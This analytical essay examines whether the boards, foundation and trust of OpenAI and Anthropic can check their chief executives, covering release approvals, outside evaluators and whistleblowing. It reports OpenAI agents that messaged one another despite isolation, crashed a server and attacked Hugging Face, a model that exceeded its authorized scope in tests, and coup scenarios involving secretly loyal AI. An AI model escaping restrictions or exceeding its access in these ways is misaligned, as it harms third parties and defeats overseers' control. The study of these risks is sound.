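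The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for acquisitions. The foundation would lose these powers only if its own board gave up the Class N stock.

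The agreement between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI gives the foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but omits that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, which campaigns on OpenAI's charitable duties, therefore describes the right to fire directors as non-exclusive. If other shareholders can also remove directors, they could dismiss one they disliked, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

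The attorneys general also secured ways to watch what the foundation does with its powers:

- The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
- California can hire experts to examine such a plan at the foundation's expense.
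- Senior people from the company must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer provides it, along with outside lawyers.

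Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent. California's attorney general was already responsible for supervising charities like OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023, and can now also enforce specific written promises. But California only gets notice of changes to the structure and can't veto them, and the agreement doesn't require notice before a board dismisses or reinstates a chief executive.

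On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Suppose the board again wanted to dismiss a chief executive for a lack of candor, and a lawyer classed that as a question of trust rather than safety, as WilmerHale did. The directors would then have to weigh the loss to shareholders, which the 2023 board did not have to do. The foundation's directors could still put the mission first and replace the company's board, but most of them also sit on that board.

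### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on safety. Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

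The conditions of 2025 made the safety committee part of the foundation and gave it power over the company. It can review how OpenAI develops and releases models, demand safety measures, and halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. Its chair can't be one of the company's directors but may attend all board meetings and receives everything the directors receive.

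So although the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, the committee can overrule that decision. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The same article notes that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems. Most boards work in private, so his silence doesn't show that the committee was passive, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee has refused anything. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), makes the same point about OpenAI's governance in general.

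The committee's effectiveness depends heavily on what it learns. Kolter's right to see the company board's papers is an improvement on 2023, when directors complained of finding things out from Twitter or in a corridor. But if management keeps something from the company's directors, as the former directors say happened to them, the papers won't contain it.

### Who sits on the boards now?

In mid-2026 the foundation had eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Kolter, the former charity executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

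David Vélez, who founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American custody bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021. He now advises the American government on AI safety and will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI.

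Christiano is the least likely of the new directors to defer. When he joined, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano's appointment also met Delaware's deadline for the foundation to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board, which was a year after the restructuring. California requires at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano.

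These appointments bring the foundation's board to eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Aprill worries that directors who sit on both will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation has a similar problem because its wealth depends on the company's value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held about $140 billion in company equity at the end of 2025, plus $27 billion in rights to more shares. A decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $14 billion, compared with the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025. The directors in 2023 controlled a company whose profits mattered much less to the nonprofit's plans.

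Only two of the eleven directors, D'Angelo and Altman, were on the board before Altman became chief executive. The other nine joined later, so co-option is 0.82. The measure is crude here, because the directors who had dismissed Altman also negotiated the deal that made Taylor chair, and Christiano clearly has his own views. Still, co-option was the best predictor of which boards act against a chief executive, and by that measure this board looks much weaker than the 2023 board.

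### Musk's lawsuit and a possible listing

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a moneymaking business. After three weeks of testimony, an Oakland jury decided in two hours that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, May 18, 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

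The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to the charity. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that he can't appeal before the rest of the case ends unless the court grants a separate final judgment, which it hadn't done by the autumn. His antitrust claims continue alongside mediation. For now, the two attorneys general are best placed to enforce the mission from outside.

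OpenAI was still private when it appointed the two bankers, but the appointments looked like preparation for a stock market listing. Asianet Newsable reported that Vince will chair the audit committee and that a listing could come as early as the end of 2026. Dina, citing Bloomberg, gave 2027 as the earliest date. If the foundation keeps its Class N stock, people who buy OpenAI's shares in a listing will have no vote on its directors, much like Microsoft in 2023.

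## Would a trust or foundation check a chief executive better than shareholders do?

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can replace company directors without waiting for the share price to fall. Shareholders react mostly to poor returns and bear only part of the harm a company does to other people, so a body with no interest in profit might act when they wouldn't. It could also be worse than shareholders at checking a chief executive, because trustees gain nothing personally from a well-run company and may know little about it. The longest record of foundation control comes from ordinary businesses, mainly in northern Europe, whose founders left them to foundations.

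### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared such companies with other Danish firms in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often. Earlier studies had found them roughly as profitable as companies with ordinary owners.

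A foundation may dismiss fewer managers because it doesn't mistake a bad year for bad management. This would fit Fisman and colleagues' finding that boards with more protection from shareholders kept better chief executives. A foundation may also be slow to dismiss managers because nobody presses it to act. The profits of foundation-owned companies are evidence against widespread neglect, but not strong evidence, since founders probably left strong companies to foundations more often than weak ones.

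Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. Among more than a hundred Danish companies, those whose foundation boards were more separate from the people running the business did better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors judge a company more as an owner would when they aren't also involved in managing it. OpenAI's foundation has little of this separation, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board, while Anthropic's trustees are a separate group from its directors.

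The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about three-quarters of Novo Nordisk's votes through a holding company, showed in 2025 that a foundation can act forcefully. In May, after the share price had more than halved in a year, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave, and the foundation's chair began attending board meetings. In October the company's chair and six other directors said they would leave too, because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair then became chair of the company's board. But the foundation acted after a fall in the share price that would have alarmed any shareholder.

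Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that companies like Bosch, Mozilla, Patagonia, Hershey and Novo Nordisk are a good guide to OpenAI and Anthropic. The first three belong to organizations with a mission, but they have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but the organizations that control them want much the same things as those investors. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where self-appointed people can override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

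### Guardians who do too little, or too much

Most critics expect mission guardians, the people with this kind of power, to do too little. An AI company needs investors' money and the help of large technology companies. Its founders may be very hard to replace, and employees who own shares want the price to rise. A note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Fried and Reiter cite, calls such employees "superstakeholders." If all these people want the company to grow faster, a few guardians without shareholders' support will probably give in.

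Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but they are just as worried about the reverse. Shareholders can pay directors in shares and vote them out. Nobody can measure the benefit to humanity well enough to pay guardians by results, and guardians who choose their own successors are accountable to no one. Guardians might therefore make a decision that hurts investors and also sets back the mission as they understand it. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and say it has happened at two of the three companies.

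Guardians who do too little would leave a dangerous chief executive in office. Those who intervene too much might dismiss a good one, or dismiss a bad one so clumsily that he or she returns with more power.

### The dispute at Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board for the subsidiary, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand and what the agreement called its social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

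In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organized counterboycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. In 2022, before the contract ran out, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories it controls. During the dispute, according to Fried and Reiter, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

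Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That is a reason to look closely at what he and Reiter infer from their account, though it doesn't make the account wrong.

The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever's share price also fell in January 2022, when investors learned of its unrelated, failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. An activist investor would have had plenty to complain about without Ben & Jerry's. The Ben & Jerry's dispute clearly cost Unilever money and distracted the company, but the timing alone is not enough evidence to blame it for most of the lost billions.

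The harm to the mission is clearer, though it is a little strong to say the directors got "the opposite" of what they wanted. The licensee was already selling the ice cream in Israel before 2021 and would have continued if the directors had stayed silent. The directors lost the power to refuse the next renewal, because Unilever controlled the business and was willing to use that control. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "fully insulated" because investors couldn't dismiss them, but that protection didn't let them win. The case is therefore at least as much a warning about dividing authority between two bodies as about giving guardians too much of it.

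The Ben & Jerry's case also provides little evidence about checking a chief executive, because the directors were opposing the owner. Fortune (2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism. If that is true, the directors couldn't protect a chief executive who agreed with them.

Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. The attempt endangered investors but didn't ruin them, and two years later the foundation's 26 percent stake alone was worth more than the whole company had been in 2023. One bad outcome and one near miss justify caution about guardians, but they don't establish how often guardians fail.

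### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity," according to Delaware certificates that Willison (2026) quotes. The original 2021 wording referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement."

In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the board's directors through a single Class T share. The trust also advises the board and management, but it doesn't set strategy or run the company from day to day.

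Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five trustees, with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. None may have a financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms. They elect their own successors, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

After listing on Nasdaq on November 19, Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, thinks the structure also borrows from the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors.

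| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | The directors who make up a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
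| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Google and Amazon can therefore invest heavily in Anthropic without gaining a say in who sits on its board, although each could still use the computing power it supplies as leverage.

### The founders' share

The first draft of Anthropic's listing documents had no founders' share, as Legal 500 points out, and left the trust as the only special source of control. The company added the Class F share in a later draft. An entity called Founder LLC holds it, and the share always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. If A is the number of Class A votes, the Class F share must therefore have:

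Class F votes = A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499 ≈ 1.004 × A

Anthropic's founders would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder voted against them. If the Class A shares carried a billion votes, the founders' share would carry about 1,004 million. If the company then issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 2,008 million. The founders' percentage of the vote would therefore stay the same, whereas Zuckerberg's would fall if Meta issued new voting shares to other people.

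Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't have this power alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and in principle a majority decides. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, if one founder abstains, the others divide three against three, and 60 percent of Class A votes support a proposal, then 60 percent of Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes just as it would have without the founders' share.

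The founders also own nearly equal stakes in the company. In the amended prospectus, Dario Amodei had about 245 million Class A shares, counting some options, and the founder with the fewest had about 241 million. This arrangement therefore depends less on one person than Musk's at SpaceX does. Four of the other founders could outvote Amodei, and group decisions are less prone to one person's errors. But all seven founders came from OpenAI together, and the company's president is Amodei's sister Daniela. If she sides with him, four of the other five would have to oppose him to outvote him.

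The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It starts to lapse only if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then takes it back without payment after a further 450 days, about 18 months in total. As founders leave, fewer people control the same votes. If only three were left, any two could direct 50.1 percent of the votes, and those two could be the Amodeis.

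Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. But the board will then become staggered, with directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Aggarwal and colleagues found that votes against directors had no significant effect on staggered boards, so public shareholders will gain less influence than they might expect.

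### What the founders say they need it for

Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The argument is that investors might push a company with a dangerous technology to take risks for short-term returns, and that people who have worked on its safety for years should be able to refuse. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, so they would personally gain less from giving in. The structure also makes a hostile takeover harder, which could matter a great deal if the buyer intended to misuse the company's models.

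UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a warning in the filing that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of investors. Investors who bought shares in November could at least read the warning before buying, whereas Meta's shareholders faced a change to a company they already owned.

There is a reasonable case for protecting the founders from investors, but it doesn't justify protecting the chief executive from everyone. The founders' share provides some of both kinds of protection, because it lets Amodei and his closest colleagues choose the directors whom the trust doesn't.

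TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that in late 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. His answer was meant to reassure people who feared that a trust or board would intervene too much, but it might worry someone who fears that it would intervene too little.

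### Who can overrule the trust?

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could once remove its trustees, according to Fried and Reiter's account in May 2026, though the company hadn't published the full details. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch." They think it makes double trouble less likely, but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little, because they might lose their power if they annoy investors.

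loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, looked for this provision in the company's charter shortly before the listing and didn't find it. The charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust itself agreed, along with large majorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

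*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes from the public filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would explain why employees have a class of shares that votes only on special matters. It doesn't settle whether outside investors have lost their earlier power over the trust or still hold it as well.

If thezvi is right, the people who could remove the check now include those it exists to supervise. OpenAI employees helped bring back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's directors dismissed its chief executive, employees might be able to formally vote against the trust that chose those directors. The trustees would know this, which could affect their decisions even if nobody ever called a vote.

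The employees' votes may help because they are allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity, which gives the most say to those who have given up the most money. Those employees should care less about the share price than the "superstakeholders" critics have in mind, but they still work for the founders and may admire them.

Even if the trust's Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in its charter. But under those provisions, directors must balance several interests, and courts give them wide discretion over how to do it.

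### Could the trust's directors dismiss Amodei?

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to work through the directors it elects. In early October, loops listed the board's seven seats as follows:

| Seats | Who elected the directors | Who held the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
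| 1 | Holders of voting preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant |

Hastings co-founded Netflix and is the lead independent director. Liddell served in Donald Trump's first White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Since the listing, general shareholders have elected the directors the trust does not choose, which in practice lets the founders choose them.

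With seven directors voting, a dismissal needs four votes. If the three directors outside the trust's group support Amodei, all four in that group have to vote to dismiss him. The vacancy made his position even safer, because the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. The following table applies that rule literally and assumes Amodei votes on his own dismissal.

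| Directors elected by the trust | Who votes to dismiss him | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All four | 4 to 3 | He loses his job |
| 4 | Three of them | 3 to 4 | He stays |
| 3 | All three | 3 to 3 | He breaks the tie and stays |
| 3 | All three, and one other director | 4 to 2 | He loses his job |

A court might well object if a chief executive used a tie-breaking vote to save his own job, and the company may have changed the rule when it went public. But the example shows how important it is to fill the fourth seat.

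Requiring four people to agree unanimously is also a much stricter test than it may seem. Suppose that Amodei clearly ought to go, and that each of the trust's four directors has an 80 percent chance of seeing this and voting to remove him. If they decide independently, the chance that all four vote to remove him is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If all seven directors on a board had the same 80 percent chance, the chance of getting at least four votes would be about 97 percent. Real directors talk to one another, which could persuade a hesitant one but could also leave each of them silent because nobody else has objected, as Westphal and Bednar found.

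The trust can also remove a director who refuses to act and elect someone else. The trustees would have to agree that the director was wrong, find a replacement and then wait for the new board to vote. By then Amodei would probably know what was coming. OpenAI's directors had tried to keep Altman from finding out in advance, but a slower process might have helped them avoid some of their mistakes.

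Dismissing Amodei might not remove him from the board, either. The founders' votes could keep him in a seat the trust doesn't control, where he would help supervise his successor.

### Who chooses, and what do they know?

The trustees' strongest advantage is that they can choose directors without the chief executive. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all count as co-opted directors, because the trust didn't exist until two years after Amodei and his colleagues founded the company. This is normally a bad sign, but if the trustees find their own candidates, these directors probably owe Amodei less than co-opted directors usually owe a chief executive.

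Anthropic has weakened this advantage by putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally forbid this because she is an executive, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the trust elects a majority of its directors. The trust arrangement was meant to make the board more independent, yet it has allowed her to help choose directors. Financial Express reports that she also chairs the board, so the company has separated the jobs of chair and chief executive without appointing an outsider as chair.

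How much harm this does depends on how the trustees find candidates. If they search for candidates themselves, the committee may matter only for the seats the founders would control anyway. If they usually wait for the company to suggest people, Shivdasani and Yermack's discouraging findings about chief executives on nominating committees are a better guide.

Trustees are also further from the company than directors. Directors hear from management, while trustees may hear mainly from directors and management. Directors can need a year or more to learn a business, so a trustee who serves only one year might leave just as they were becoming useful. One-year terms also give the other trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague who has become a nuisance.

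Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they can support an expensive safety decision without losing money. A Reuters report carried by The Standard put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. A safety decision that reduced that value by a tenth would cost shareholders $150 billion and the trustees nothing, while a similar decision at OpenAI would cost its foundation a large sum. But the trustees also gain nothing financially if they catch a chief executive's mistake. Israeli directors in a similar position approved nearly everything in the board minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied.

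Anthropic's success may make the trustees more reluctant to act against Dario Amodei, its chief executive. The company's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, results like these give a chief executive more bargaining power over the board. The effect should be weaker here because the trustees don't bargain with Amodei over their own seats. But they could still conclude that he is too valuable to lose, even though revenue is very weak evidence of whether he is running a small risk of a disaster.

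thezvi complains that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The company's own statements partly support this. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah praising his background in law, governance and international affairs. A trustee with that experience could judge whether Amodei had lied to his directors, which was the complaint against Altman. It would be harder for such a trustee to tell whether an honest chief executive was about to train or release a dangerous model, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are best known for their work in entertainment, government and pharmaceuticals.

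## Do AI companies differ in ways that strengthen or weaken the check?

Most research on boards concerns companies whose mistakes mainly cost their shareholders money, whereas some of the decisions an AI company's board supervises could do irreversible harm. The directors may have a formal say over individual products, but they depend on management for nearly everything they know about unreleased ones. The chief executive needs staff who are very hard to replace, at least for now.

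### Who approves a release?

At OpenAI, a board committee can stop a product from going on sale, a decision that ordinary boards rarely make. This makes the check stronger than if directors could only hire and fire. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes the basic procedure. A Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group.

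The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a particular model. It also predates the restructuring, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, so it omits the committee's newer power to require safety measures. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, but the new document refers readers to the older one for details of release decisions.

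Anthropic's arrangements are harder to establish. Until February 2026, its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" on the staff. The company then rewrote the policy. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over a dangerous model, and a law professor he interviewed had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Since April, the company has had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026).

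At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one paragraph long and promises clear responsibilities and "escalation procedures" without naming anyone. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin.

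| Company | Who approves a release | What a board or trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | The foundation's safety committee can demand reports and halt a release |
| Anthropic | Unclear from the prospectus | The trust receives briefings and can request outside review of risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum | Some Alphabet directors sit on a council with senior managers; the safety framework names no board body with a veto |

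The best evidence that a board body has used such a power comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony was sworn, but Kolter has an interest in showing that the committee works. Not For Private Gain does not quote him on which models the committee delayed or for how long, and waiting a few days for a missing test would be a much milder step than refusing a release the chief executive badly wants.

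### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation after tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's framework. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

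OpenAI's public accounts don't make clear whether management or a board body made these decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that "we" are pausing training and holding back models, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later described the September pause as the company's decision, made despite the competitive disadvantage. The two delays Kolter described can't be these pauses, because the trial ended in May.

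The wording fits a decision by management slightly better, but a company would probably say "we" in either case. If the committee forced a reluctant chief executive to stop, the check passed the hardest test any AI company's board has faced since 2023. If Altman chose to stop, the pauses are evidence of his caution, and he could have chosen otherwise.

The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic, which delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report summarized by the Greek site InfoCom. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which allows management to be careful but does not require it.

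### Could directors find out for themselves?

Directors depend on management for information, and this is a bigger problem at an AI company than elsewhere. A retailer's directors can visit a shop or read what customers say, but nobody outside an AI company can try a model before its release, when the danger may be greatest.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a timeline compiled by Not For Private Gain, the agents had been exchanging messages since May 12, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Staff noticed the messages but didn't understand their significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and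 resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend. OpenAI took another week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

Nobody has said publicly what the Safety and Security Committee knew. Even an honest chief executive could not have told it that an attack was under way, because management didn't know. At Tyco, by contrast, managers hid payments they knew about. Directors of an AI company therefore need someone to look for problems that management has missed, as well as someone to check what management reports. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff for this work.

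In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Altman promised the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organizations, but they offer less than he promised, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and other critics pointed out. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.) The terms vary:

- Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
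- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, and will report to the company and the public, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will work under "agreed access," with a narrower scope than the one it had itself proposed for such assessments.
- Goodfire will have what it calls "deep access" so that it can monitor training runs and look inside models for the causes of bad behavior.

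Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

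These restrictions would matter less if the assessors worked for the board, as financial auditors have worked for audit committees since 2002. The published terms of OpenAI's program are closer to the older practice, in which management chose the auditor. Still, directors can read whatever the assessors publish, which gives them more information than the board had in 2023.

Anthropic's trust has a power closer to that of an audit committee. Since April 2026, it can request outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers it selects. METR reviewed part of one report, on the risks of automated research, in May, according to METR's list of publications. But the trust's power comes from a policy that Anthropic has revised several times this year, and the update log doesn't show whether the trust could block a revision that removed this power.

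Outside reviewers face limits too. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because it had signed nondisclosure agreements and lacked the necessary access. Access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and raw records of the models' reasoning. The companies still decided which nonpublic information METR could publish, but each also received a private report that its directors could ask to see.

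Even good access may produce more material than people can read. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A director who used the investigation's findings would therefore depend partly on the same kind of AI system that was being investigated.

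All of these arrangements are voluntary. So is the White House accord of September 29, in which six technology companies promised stronger internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Press reports say the accord has no legal force. OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of keeping that promise. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. Management would find it harder to narrow an audit required by law than one under a contract it negotiates itself.

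The clearest duty already in force concerns whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage severe risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Directors could therefore learn of a complaint against the chief executive without the chief executive being told.

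This is an improvement on 2023, but it depends on an employee recognizing the danger and being willing to speak up. The information in a quarterly report can also be up to three months old.

### Would automation remove the staff's power?

In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to leave with the chief executive. They could in principle also threaten to leave if a chief executive ordered something reckless. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. They are concerned with small groups seizing power over a country, but they count the leaders of AI companies among those who might try.

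The paper starts from the fact that anyone who abuses power has always needed the cooperation of other people, such as soldiers and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a leader no longer needs those people's consent. The danger grows if only a few people can use the most capable systems, or if the systems are loyal to the leader instead of to the law or the organization, especially if someone has secretly built in that loyalty. The paper therefore recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help anyone abuse power in this way, and that no one have sole access to the best models.

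Automation would also reduce the number of people who might tell the board what is happening. Suppose that everyone working on a reckless project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people work on it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| People working on the project | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 87% |
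| 20 | 18% |

The numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. But legal protection for whistleblowers is a much weaker check on the chief executive if AI does nearly all the work and the chief executive picks the few people who remain.

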